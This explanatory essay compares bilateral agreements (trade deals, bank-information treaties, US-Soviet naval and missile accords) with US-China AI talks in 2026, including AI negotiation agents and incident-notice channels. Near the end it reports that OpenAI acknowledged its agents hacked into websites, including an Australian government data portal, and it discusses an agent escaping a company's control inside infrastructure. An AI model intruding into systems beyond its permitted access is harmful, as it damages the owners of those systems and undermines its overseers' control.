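Kong and colleagues conclude that the rate of agreement is a poor measure of what deals are worth. Their results support a milder version of this claim, because the agents rank in the same order on both measures but the gaps between them differ greatly. The simplest AI agent reached agreement far more often than the one following fixed rules and scored 10 points higher. TACTIC scored another 12 points higher with only a small increase in agreements. In one game, an agent won a friendly but vague promise of access for its machinery, and the unmet part of its export target fell only from 24% to 21%. A narrower deal with exact terms reduced it to 10%.

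TACTIC also improved with practice. Over 20 games against the same opponents, its score rose from about 58 to 73, while a version that kept no memory between games reached 65.

The published results do not show whether the agents' gains came at other countries' expense. In each game, one type of agent ran three countries and another type ran the other three. Kong and colleagues report the average score of each type's countries, but give no separate figure for countries outside a particular deal. TACTIC's high score may come from new trade or from market share that its rivals lost. Rerunning a game without one of its deals and comparing the scores of the other four countries would help show how much came from each. The researchers also caution that the score does not measure welfare and that the simulation does not forecast real trade.

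### More deals, sooner

Trade agreements take a long time to write. Indonesia announced its framework with the United States in July 2025 and signed the full agreement seven months later. AI advisers could compare thousands of tariff lines, draft schedules and estimate what a concession would cost, which would most help small ministries facing a large partner's deadline. Pairs of countries that never thought a deal worth sending a delegation for might then sign one. But some of the seven-month delay was probably political, and faster drafting would not shorten that part.

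More deals would not necessarily mean larger gains. The countries in the Uruguay Round simulation negotiate better than any AI could, since bargaining takes them no time or effort and each pair always reaches the best deal available to it. Without the most-favoured-nation rule, their deals leave the world slightly poorer than no deals at all. Real negotiators are slower and miss some deals, and when agreements are exclusive, some of the deals they miss might have hurt everyone else.

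Better advice would not solve this either. An adviser that valued Australia's two deals one at a time would predict a small gain, while one that simulated all seven deals would correctly predict a large loss. But Australia would probably sign both of its deals anyway, because it cannot stop the other countries from signing theirs, and it would lose even more by refusing.

Easier negotiation looks more useful with the rule in force, because every additional tariff cut then helps countries outside the talks. Some deals also become worthwhile only when others are under way, as the one between the United States and Japan did. AI could help negotiators put many such cuts into one package, but countries would still be tempted to let others make the concessions.

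An AI mediator that counted C's losses would advise A to remove its tariffs for everyone. The three countries together would gain $250 instead of losing $20, but B would earn half as much as it would from an exclusive deal, and B would also have to agree to use the mediator.

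## Treaties to exchange bank information, signed two by two

An exclusive tariff cut can move orders for cloth or toys from one country to another. Bank deposits move far more easily, so if a treaty covers one country's banks, depositors may move their money to another country's banks. Tax havens signed hundreds of bilateral treaties to exchange bank information after 2009, and economists have used banking statistics to study what happened to the deposits.

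### Twelve treaties each

French banks report the income on French residents' savings to the tax authorities. Swiss banks did not, so France had to rely on savers to declare that income themselves. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) cites an estimate that households kept about 8% of their financial wealth, roughly $6 trillion, in tax havens.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had urged tax havens since the late 1990s to sign treaties to exchange information, but most refused. In April 2009, during the financial crisis, the G20 countries threatened sanctions against any haven that did not sign at least 12 treaties. Within five days every haven had promised to do so, and the G20 declared the era of bank secrecy over. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year.

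These treaties provided information only on request. A government had to name the taxpayer and document its suspicion, which was hard to do for an account it didn't know existed. The United States made only 894 requests between 2006 and 2010 under its more than 80 treaties, although a single Swiss bank had admitted to having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

Twelve treaties per haven also left most of the world uncovered. Johannesen and Zucman counted 52 havens and about 220 countries and territories that might sign with them, so a full network would have needed around 11,000 treaties. By mid-2011, treaties and changes in havens' own laws had made exchange possible in 1,025 cases, about 9% of the total. Almost a third of the treaties that havens signed in 2009 were with other havens, which didn't help the countries losing tax revenue. Better negotiators would not have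 helped much, because the treaties all used the OECD's standard wording.

### Where the money went

Johannesen and Zucman obtained confidential data from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which collects statistics from central banks. The data show, for example, how much French residents held in Swiss banks in each quarter from the end of 2003 to the middle of 2011. They cover 13 havens, which hold about three-quarters of the deposits in all havens that report to the BIS.

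The two economists compared each country's deposits in each haven before and after a treaty, and used pairs without a treaty to estimate what would have happened anyway. This method accounts for lasting differences between pairs, such as distance, and for worldwide events such as the financial crisis. As a check, they ran the same comparison on deposits that banks hold with each other, which play no part in personal tax evasion, and found that the treaties had no effect on them.

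A treaty reduced the partner country's deposits in the haven by about 11%. Some of the deposits belonged to companies that had no reason to react. If tax evaders owned half of them, as Johannesen and Zucman assume, the evaders' deposits fell by about 22%, so most of the hidden money stayed in the haven.

Much of the rest seems to have gone to other havens. Each further treaty that France signed raised French deposits by 1.2% in havens that had no treaty with France, but not in havens that did. Between 2007 and 2011, foreign deposits grew by 60% in Cyprus, which signed only two treaties that met the OECD's standard, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19. Total foreign deposits in all the havens that report to the BIS stayed at around $2.7 trillion. In one French case, secret recordings caught a wealth manager advising a very rich client to move $160 million from Switzerland to Hong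 Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to exchange information with France.

These estimates allow a rough calculation of leakage. Suppose French residents hold 100 units in havens, 10 of them in Switzerland. When Johannesen and Zucman weighted treaties by the deposits they covered, a treaty with Switzerland reduced the Swiss deposits by about 14%, or 1.4 units, and raised French deposits in the other havens by about 1.2%, or 1.1 units. Roughly four-fifths of the money that left Switzerland would therefore have reappeared in another haven. This share is very uncertain because the estimated rise elsewhere was only marginally significant (p = .057). A standard 95% interval for the share runs from none of the money that left to more than all of it.

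Another weakness in the evidence is that Johannesen and Zucman could no longer detect relocation after controlling for each haven's good and bad years, although this also removes much of the variation that could reveal it.

Tax compliance could also have improved without changing the total, if savers left their money in place and began to pay tax on it. Swiss records can help test this, because savers from the European Union could choose whether Swiss banks disclosed their interest income to their home country. French residents disclosed only about 10% of their interest income in 2011. The disclosed share rose across Europe after 2006, but no faster in countries that had signed a treaty with Switzerland than in those that had not.

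### One agreement, switched on pair by pair

In 2014 the OECD published the Common Reporting Standard, which replaced exchange on request with automatic exchange. Each year, banks and other financial institutions report the balances and investment income of their foreign clients to their own tax authority, which sends the data to the clients' home countries. The first exchanges took place in September 2017.

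Nearly all countries that adopt the standard sign the same multilateral agreement, so they don't have to negotiate thousands of separate treaties with one another. But the agreement takes effect between two jurisdictions only when each has selected the other, so a country can sign without committing to exchange data with every other signatory.

The March 2020 revision of *Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage 2018) puts the number of exchange relationships at about 4,000, up from 2,600 in a 2019 version. The OECD's official list, *Automatic Exchange of Information*, shows each relationship from the sender's side, so two countries that send each other data appear twice. The 4,000 represents between 2,000 and 4,000 pairs, depending on whether it was counted the same way, out of the 5,671 that the 107 signatories at the time could have formed.

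The network has probably grown since. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello, 2026), a review for the EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris, reports 125 participating tax administrations in 2025. The network is still incomplete: the Bahamas had activated exchange with 73 jurisdictions by 12 March 2026, according to Orbitax's *Bahamas Updates CRS Activation List* (2026). Some of the missing partners are probably other havens that levy no income tax and have no use for the data. Others may be poor countries, because a country must normally be able to collect and send its own data in order to receive any. Parrinello recommends relaxing this rule for tax administrations that lack the capacity.

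### What automatic exchange did to deposits

Most studies find that automatic exchange had a larger effect than the earlier treaties. *Hidden Treasures* (Beer, Coelho and Leduc, 2019), an International Monetary Fund study, found that automatic exchange reduced foreign-owned deposits in havens by 25% on average, while exchange on request had no significant effect. *Automatic for the (tax) people* (Bénétrix, Emter and Schmitz, 2023) used newer BIS data that separate households from companies and financial firms. Deposits fell by far the most among households, the group most likely to be hiding money from the tax authorities.

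| Study | Period | Deposits measured | Type of exchange | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johannesen and Zucman | 2003–2011 | All except banks' | On request | −11% |
| Beer and colleagues | 1995–2018 | Foreign-owned | Automatic | −25% |
| Casi and colleagues | 2014–2017 | All except banks' | Automatic | −12% |
| Bénétrix and colleagues | 2014–2019 | All except banks' | Automatic | −12.5% |
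| Bénétrix and colleagues | 2014–2019 | Households' | Automatic | −28.5% |

Relocation inflates some of these figures. Suppose two havens each hold 100 units of deposits, and a treaty with one of them drives 10 units to the other. The first now holds 90 and the second 110, so a comparison shows deposits 18% lower in the haven with the treaty, although it lost only 10% and the total has not changed.

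Bénétrix and colleagues found that such relocation continued under automatic exchange. When a country such as Germany gained automatic exchange with one more haven, its households' deposits rose by 3.1% in each haven that had not joined. After allowing for this, they estimated that deposits fell by about 14% in participating havens, half the figure in the table, and rose by 7.6% in the others.

Total deposits in havens eventually fell, from $2.9 trillion in 2008 to $1.6 trillion in 2019, but information exchange accounts for only part of the decline. An OECD study covering a narrower group of financial centres, summarised by JD Supra, found a fall of $551 billion by early 2018 and attributed 20–25% of it, or $110–138 billion, to automatic exchange.

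### The exit through the United States

The United States, which Parrinello calls the world's largest financial centre, has not joined the Common Reporting Standard. Casi and colleagues tested whether savers moved money there. They followed the deposits of EU and OECD residents from late 2014 to the third quarter of 2017, and compared six havens and the United States with other countries. Deposits in the havens fell by about $46 billion after the havens passed laws to adopt the standard. Deposits in the United States rose by 10.9%, or about $60 billion, once most countries had begun collecting data.

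No one can tell from the data whether the same people moved the money. The American increase was larger than the fall in the six havens, so some of it must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from havens outside the sample or from savers with ordinary reasons to hold dollars. Casi and colleagues found no similar rise in other countries that might attract secretive savers, which supports their explanation. But they caution that the standard may not account for the whole change, and other events in the United States at the same time could have affected the estimate.

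The United States has little to gain from joining the Common Reporting Standard because it already receives this kind of information. Under a 2010 American law, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, foreign banks must report on their American clients, and by 2022 the United States had bilateral agreements with 113 countries to enforce this. It sends much less in return. According to Casi and colleagues, it does not pass on the names of people who own accounts through passive companies. Noked notes in *Should the United States Adopt CRS?* that a report by Congress's audit office did not recommend adopting the standard.

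These agreements are bilateral, like the treaties of 2009, yet they cover most of the important havens. A country with enough power over foreign banks can stop its own taxpayers from hiding money in most havens by signing one agreement at a time. France could not do the same by signing with Switzerland.

### How much coverage was needed

Swiss deposits did fall after a French treaty, but most of the money may still have been in havens, so adding up the falls in each pair would greatly overstate what France gained. Each treaty also affected the value of the others. Bénétrix and colleagues found that a new agreement reduced deposits by more when agreements with other havens already covered a larger share of a country's deposits. One would expect this if evaders respond by looking for another haven, because each agreement leaves fewer to choose from.

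Their estimates allow a rough calculation of how much coverage was needed before the total fell. During the study period, automatic exchange covered an average of 28% of a country's haven deposits. Out of 100 units, the 28 covered would fall by 14%, or about 4 units, while the other 72 would rise by 7.6%, or about 5.5 units, for a net rise of about 1.5 units. Treaties are unlikely to have made people hide more money, so this result is best read as no change in the total. The table extends the calculation to wider coverage.

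| Share of haven deposits covered | Change in covered havens | Change in other havens | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | −14% | +8% | +2% |
| 50% | −16% | +14% | −1% |
| 75% | −19% | +22% | −9% |
| 90% | −21% | +27% | −16% |
| 100% | −22% | none left | −22% |

On these figures, the total starts to fall when agreements cover a little under half of the deposits, and half of the full effect appears only at about 80% coverage. The estimates come from the eight havens that report household deposits separately, and nobody has tested whether they hold at coverage much higher than the average in the data. They do fit what happened from 2009 to 2011, when havens could exchange information with only about 9% of their potential partners and the total did not change.

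This pattern is close to a threshold benefit, since early agreements achieve little by themselves but become more valuable as others are signed. It is not a weakest-link problem, because a few small havens that stay out do not cancel the gain. At 90% coverage, the total still falls by 16%.

But the remaining havens become harder to persuade as others join. In the table, a haven that stays out gains 8% when coverage is low and 27% when nearly every other haven has joined. Because secrecy becomes more profitable as it becomes rarer, Johannesen and Zucman favour a single "big bang" agreement with all havens over signing them up one after another.

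### Coverage on paper and in practice

Deposit figures may also understate the effect of the Common Reporting Standard. According to Parrinello, offshore wealth has not fallen since the standard was introduced, but the share hidden from tax authorities has. Researchers using Danish tax records estimated that automatic exchange may have closed up to 70% of Denmark's offshore tax gap, the tax lost on undeclared wealth abroad. Many savers apparently kept their money offshore while their tax office learned about it. Parrinello warns that other countries may not do as well, because they vary in the quality of the data they receive and in their capacity to use it.

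People can still hide money in a haven that joins the standard but doesn't enforce its rules. *Lost in Information* (Alstadsæter, Casi and colleagues, 2024) studied bank transfers to Norway and found that people brought significantly more money home from havens after the standard took effect. Parrinello reports that an earlier version of the paper found that repatriation rose by up to 73% from havens that enforced the rules strictly and did not change where enforcement was weak.

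Account holders can also avoid reporting in a haven that takes part. A bank may leave the reporting to an investment company that holds the account, and the client may control that company. Leaked records from an Isle of Man bank show that the bank itself did not have to report 81% of the wealth owned by residents of participating countries. Bénétrix and colleagues found that the deposits that financial companies in one haven hold in another rose after both havens had joined, a sign of the same problem.

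Some savers have switched to assets that the standard does not cover. Parrinello cites an estimate that about 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, some $45 billion, went into British real estate. By January 2026, 76 countries had committed to exchanging data on crypto-assets but only 26 to exchanging data on property. The first exchanges under both schemes are due in 2028.

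## The American–Soviet agreements of 1972 on naval incidents and missiles

On 25 May 1972, at the Moscow summit between President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, the two governments signed an agreement on how their warships should behave when they meet. A saver can avoid a bank-information treaty by moving money to a haven that has not signed one, but the naval agreement has no similar loophole because only American and Soviet ships are involved in these meetings. The next day, Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements on nuclear missiles and the defences against them.

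The naval agreement was still in force in 2023, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The missile agreements and all their successors have ended, the last of them in February 2026. The same two governments signed both kinds in the same week, so a difference in trust or bargaining skill probably doesn't explain the different outcomes. Other countries' weapons affected the value of the missile agreements, but their ships hardly affected that of the naval one.

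### Rules for ships that meet at sea

In the 1960s, the American and Soviet navies followed each other dangerously closely. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, describes aircraft passing near one another, ships bumping, and both making threatening movements. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with two Soviet warships on successive days in the Sea of Japan. A captain who mistook one of these manoeuvres for an attack might have opened fire.

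The United States proposed talks on naval incidents in March 1968, but Moscow did not accept until November 1970. Smith writes in the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that naval staffs then needed only two nine-day sessions, because the discussion was practical and drew little political attention. The whole process took more than four years, and AI could have done little to speed it up, since most of that time passed before the Soviet government was willing to talk.

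Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, ships had to stay far enough apart to avoid collisions, avoid disrupting the other navy's formations, and signal their intentions by flag, sound or light. Ships shadowing the other side had to keep a safe distance. Crews could not aim guns or missile launchers at passing ships as if to attack, or shine searchlights at their bridges, and pilots could not perform aerobatics above them. The agreement set no minimum distance in metres, so captains had to judge what was safe.

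Disputes about those judgements went first to the naval attachés in the two capitals and then to an annual review between the navies. The review went ahead even in 1980. The historian David Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, writes that the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules six times between 11 and 18 April that year, while the USS *Harlan County* was observing Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. Two more incidents followed that month. Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan the previous December, and the head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May. A legal adviser at the Pentagon, M. J. Cifrino, objected that Moscow could then claim that the United States had breached the agreement, and that the review was the place to seek redress for violations. The Americans went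 to Moscow but declined the usual lavish entertainment outside the capital, and their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

In 1983, the American navy secretary, John Lehman, said the agreement had "worked very well." When a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review and it stopped. The Americans also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. Lehman wanted a much larger fleet to confront the Soviet navy, so he had little reason to overpraise an agreement with Moscow. Still, he was giving his judgement, not a count of incidents, and nobody can observe how the two fleets would have behaved without the rules. The rules did not end dangerous flying. In April 2016, two Russian attack aircraft made low, close passes over the destroyer USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, according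 to the U.S. Naval Institute.

### Twelve agreements with one navy

Other NATO members later signed similar agreements with Moscow, one at a time. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve, including the American one. Britain signed in 1986, West Germany in 1988, France, Italy and Norway in 1989, Spain and the Netherlands in 1990, and Canada in 1991. Greece and Portugal also signed, and Turkey reached its agreement with Russia in 2004.

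Thirteen states can form 78 pairs, but only the 12 pairs that included the Soviet Union needed an agreement, because NATO navies did not harass one another. Britain signed its agreement 14 years after the United States did. The British agreement reduced dangerous meetings between British and Soviet ships, and that would have been worth about as much to Britain if the United States had never signed. Each navy could see how the other's ships behaved, so no pair depended on anyone else to police its agreement.

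The benefit is therefore very close to pairwise-additive, although two small effects reach beyond each pair. A collision that led to war between the superpowers would have harmed everyone, so outsiders also gained something from the American agreement. Later signatories could work from its text, which made their own talks easier. Because both effects are helpful, adding up the pairs' own gains would slightly understate the total. There was no obvious leakage, since a Soviet captain who kept clear of American ships did not need to harass British ones instead.

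Agreements modelled on the 1972 one are more useful to some pairs of states than to others. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues against one between the United States and China. It contends that the Soviet navy operated around the world, whereas China's disputed behaviour is in nearby seas, where it has broken promises to its neighbours. It adds that international collision rules already cover much of what an agreement would. If so, a US-China agreement would add little, but the twelve existing agreements would be no less valuable.

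### Counting launchers from orbit

The first of the missile agreements, usually called SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. On land, the United States had 1,054 launchers and the Soviet Union about 1,600. Each could add launchers on submarines, up to 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, if it dismantled older ones. The United States accepted the lower numbers partly because it had more long-range bombers, which the freeze did not cover.

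The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side's missile defences to two sites with 100 interceptor missiles apiece, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The treaty limited defences because they can lead the other side to build more missiles. Suppose 100 of A's missiles would survive a surprise attack by B, and A thinks that is enough to deter an attack. If B builds interceptors that can stop 60 of them, A will want 60 more missiles. B will then want more interceptors, and both will spend a great deal without either gaining an advantage.

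Neither agreement provided for inspectors. Each country checked the other with what the texts call "national technical means", mainly photographic satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. A joint standing commission dealt with doubts about compliance. Relying on satellites shaped what the agreements could limit, because a satellite can photograph a missile silo or a submarine under construction but cannot show how many warheads a missile carries. The United States had already begun fitting several warheads to one missile, and the Soviet Union did the same from the mid-1970s, so the number of warheads grew while the number of launchers barely changed.

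The two governments could make and police the missile agreements alone, as they could the naval one. But with missiles, each cared about its strength relative to every country that might attack it, so an agreement between the two was enough only because the other countries were weak. In 1972, the two had over 40,000 warheads, while Britain, France and China had a few hundred among them. The two signatories therefore held about 99% of the warheads, which is comparable to a bank treaty covering 99% of the deposits.

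### How outsiders entered

In 1972, the Soviet delegation declared that if America's NATO allies, which were not party to the missile agreement, built more missile submarines than they had in service or under construction, the Soviet Union would be entitled to match the increase. The United States rejected this claim. During talks on medium-range missiles ten years later, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov offered to keep only 162 such missiles in Europe, as many as Britain and France had together. The United States refused to bargain over weapons it did not control.

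Mikhail Gorbachev eventually dropped the demand. In 1987, the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States and the Soviet Union still held about 98% of the world's warheads, so Moscow could ignore the British and French ones at little risk.

The ABM Treaty was the first to end because of countries outside it. It had benefited some of them, because small British, French and Chinese nuclear forces could still get past a Soviet defence of no more than 100 interceptors. But the United States withdrew in 2002, saying that it needed defences against missiles from smaller hostile states and against terrorists. Those states had hardly any nuclear weapons. Two states can agree to stay vulnerable to each other but be unwilling to stay vulnerable to a small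 third country.

The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019. Its main complaint was that Russia had deployed a missile the treaty banned, but American officials also pointed to China, which had never signed. Admiral Harry Harris, then the American commander in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95% of the missiles in China's rocket force would violate the treaty if China belonged to it. *Lapse of U.S.-Russia treaty leaves nuclear arms control in dangerous vacuum*, from China's state news agency Xinhua, mentions a broader American argument that the pact no longer reflected strategic realities. The treaty might have ended over the Russian missile alone, so it is hard to say how much China mattered.

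| Year | What happened | American and Soviet or Russian warheads | Everyone else's | The pair's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | SALT I and the ABM Treaty signed | about 42,000 | a few hundred | 99% |
| 1987 | INF Treaty signed | over 60,000 | about 1,000 | 98% |
| 2010 | New START signed | about 21,600 | about 1,000 | 96% |
| 2019 | INF Treaty ended | about 12,700 | about 1,200 | 91% |
| 2026 | New START expired | about 10,500 | about 1,700 | 86% |

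The figures before 2026 are rounded estimates, and those for the Soviet Union are especially rough. From 2010 the figures include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The last row combines the world total of 12,187 from Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) with the 86% share quoted by The Washington Times (2026).

The American and Russian share of the world's warheads fell mainly because the two countries' own arsenals shrank. If they still had 60,000 warheads together, the 1,700 that other countries have would be less than 3% of the total. Decades of reductions, many made under bilateral treaties, have therefore made it harder to leave other countries out of the next treaty.

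Simple algebra shows why. Let U, R and C be the American, Russian and Chinese arsenals. Suppose the United States wants to match its two rivals combined, so U must be at least R + C, while Russia wants to match the United States, so R must be at least U. Both conditions can hold only if C is zero. Now suppose Washington would settle for nine-tenths of its rivals' combined total, under a treaty that sets equal limits for the United States and Russia. China's arsenal can then be at most one-ninth of that limit, which is about 1,100 warheads if the limit is 10,000 each and about 170 if it is 1,550. A limit on relative strength can therefore stay bilateral only while the two parties' arsenals are much larger than anyone else's.

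A government that wanted only enough weapons to deter an attack would not need to match any other state's arsenal. The Washington Times article quotes the Federation of American Scientists as saying that no other nuclear-armed state sees a need for more than a few hundred warheads. On that view, which the American government has not taken, China's growth would be no reason to abandon a bilateral limit, provided the United States could still retaliate against both rivals after an attack.

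### After New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. It also let each country inspect the other's bases, and satellites could not replace these inspections. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 while promising to respect the limits, according to the Los Angeles Times article *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026).

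The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if Washington did the same, but the United States did not accept. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that real arms control was impossible without China. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026", as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reported. Russia replied that if China was included, Britain and France should be too, reviving its demand from the 1970s and 1980s.

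China refused to join. Its foreign ministry said that its nuclear forces were on a totally different scale from those of the other two, according to Tandon (2026), in *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, estimates that China has about 620 warheads. Even if China has more than 1,000 by 2030, its stockpile would be only about a quarter the size of either of the other two, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*. To reach 1,000 by the start of 2030, China would have to add about 95 a year, which is close to its average pace since 2023. However, SIPRI's latest estimate is only about 20 higher than its previous one of at least 600.

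Nobody seems sure what restraint remains between Washington and Moscow. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, the podcast hosts Lewis and Stein (2026) mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. But Tandon reports that when reporters asked whether the two countries had agreed to keep to New START's terms during talks, the White House spokeswoman answered, "Not to my knowledge." Russian officials said they would observe the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. In August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that the two countries were not discussing the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals.

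Trump, Xi and Putin held the first three-way meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but that their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals. It also notes that Xi's published remarks left out China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts first. China still insists on this condition, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. The meeting unsettled smaller countries, which feared that the three would disregard their interests, according to AAP's *Nuclear arms control dominates superpower three-way* (2026).

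Trump told Fox News that day that China had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 warheads. If those came out of the American stockpile of roughly 4,000, China's 620 warheads would rise from about 15% of the American total to about 31%. The United States would have to accept a much stronger China in relative terms to stop its buildup. An AI mediator working only for the United States and Russia could find the best possible limit for both without solving this problem. A mediator working for all three could address it, but only if they told it honestly how many weapons they need.

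### The naval agreement as a model for AI

Several writers have proposed rules for military AI based on the naval agreement. In the *Foreign Affairs* article *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, Kahn (2023) called for an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, which would set basic guidelines and a procedure for states to follow when a partly or fully autonomous system has an accident. She wanted governments to agree on it before such accidents happened.

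Kahn opens with a collision over the Black Sea in March 2023, when two Russian jets harassed an American Reaper drone for nearly half an hour and dumped fuel on it. One then clipped its propeller, and the Americans had to crash the drone into the sea. People controlled the Reaper throughout, but no one was on board. Shugart (2024) argues in *Uncrewed but Confident* that the same behaviour towards a crewed aircraft would have violated the 1972 agreement, so removing the crew can open a gap in rules that used to work.

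*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, published in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes a possible Autonomous Incidents Agreement, a forum where states would share information about the military systems they deploy that use machine learning. An annual review might work better for software than for captains. A navy that agrees to stop a dangerous manoeuvre must retrain its officers, but it could reprogram all its drones of the same type at once if its engineers understood why they had behaved that way.

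Agreements of this kind would probably add up pair by pair, as the naval ones did. CNAS (2024), the Center for a New American Security, argues that two countries may find it easier to adopt norms for uncrewed systems than a larger group would, and that others may follow if the first two have high status. Some of the benefit may not require a partner. Breaking Defense reported that participants in a wargame run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for drones even if China refused them or broke its word. A wargame can show what experts expect, but it is weak evidence of how real crews and machines would behave.

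Regular meetings may not be enough without rules of behaviour. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends regular meetings with a narrow scope, modelled on the maritime consultation agreement that the United States and China signed in 1998. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Incidents at Sea* (2009) judged that agreement inadequate after a confrontation involving an American surveillance ship in March 2009, and suggested a version of the 1972 agreement instead. The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 may also need rules of behaviour.

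The naval model also depends on knowing whose ship caused an incident. A destroyer flies a flag, so the other navy can name it at the next review. An AI system that breaks into a hospital's network may leave no sign of who launched it, and Knight and Singer (2026) point out in *America and China Can Make AI Safer* that the person responsible could be in Dalian, Dallas or Delhi. Rules between two militaries would not cover that person. They also would not limit how powerful either country's AI becomes. A bilateral limit of that kind would face the same problem as New START once others caught up, however much of the world's compute the two countries hold today.

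## The American–Chinese talks on AI in 2026

American and Chinese officials have discussed several different AI problems since 2024. The two governments can promise to warn each other about accidents without involving other countries, but an agreement between them to develop AI more slowly would work only until another country caught up.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

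The next formal session came 28 months after Geneva. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to open a dialogue between their governments, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. On 20 September, the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met in New York for trade talks, and their teams also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry counts this AI discussion as the first session of the new dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

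Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own account. Both announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which differ mainly in one term. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and Beijing called them the "AI Dialogue". According to Yeni Şafak's *US and China reach $30B tariff consensus*, the White House said both countries had agreed to use "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, but most specialists use it for systems far more capable than people. If a later agreement covered only "SI incidents", the two sides could disagree about whether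 it applied to today's systems.

The next exchange was due in November. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent said before he left for China that the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Press accounts of the summit describe the presidents' discussions but no separate session, so it is unclear whether the November round took place as planned.

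The day after the summit, Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, but he did not say what they would be or when they would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that he had told NBC the two leaders favoured "minimum guardrails", without defining them. Bessent announced that the presidents had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this agreement.

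| Subject | Position at the end of November 2026 | Are two governments enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Notices of AI incidents | Agreed in September, with few details | Yes, for incidents between them |
| Human control of weapons | Affirmed for nuclear weapons in 2024; a wider version announced by Bessent in 2026 | Largely, but other nuclear states matter too |
| Sharing methods of testing AI | Proposed by Bessent | Yes |
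| Misuse by non-state groups | A possible topic | Only until others can supply the same tools |
| Easing chip controls in return for safety measures | No deal, and the United States has tightened its controls | Partly |
| Slowing the development of the most advanced AI | No commitment | Only until others catch up |

### What the two can settle between them

An incident channel would be most useful when an AI system does something that looks like an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche describes how AI agents could gain access to sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that the intrusion was not deliberate. This possibility is no longer remote, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government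 data portal.

Suppose Washington finds an AI agent inside a power company's network, traces it to China and thinks there is a 20% chance that Beijing ordered the intrusion. If Beijing would report an accident within a day after 90% of real accidents but after only 30% of deliberate attacks, a prompt notice should reduce Washington's estimate to about 8%. But if Beijing would also send a false notice after 90% of deliberate attacks, the estimate should stay at 20%. Notices therefore need to include something an attacker would be reluctant to provide, such as the agent's activity records or a way to shut it down.

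If the two countries had a channel, the absence of a notice would also be evidence. With the first set of figures, Washington's estimate should rise to about 64% if no notice arrived within a day. That would be dangerous if a Chinese company had lost control of the agent and had not yet told its own government. The two countries would therefore gain more from the channel if each also required its companies to report such incidents quickly.

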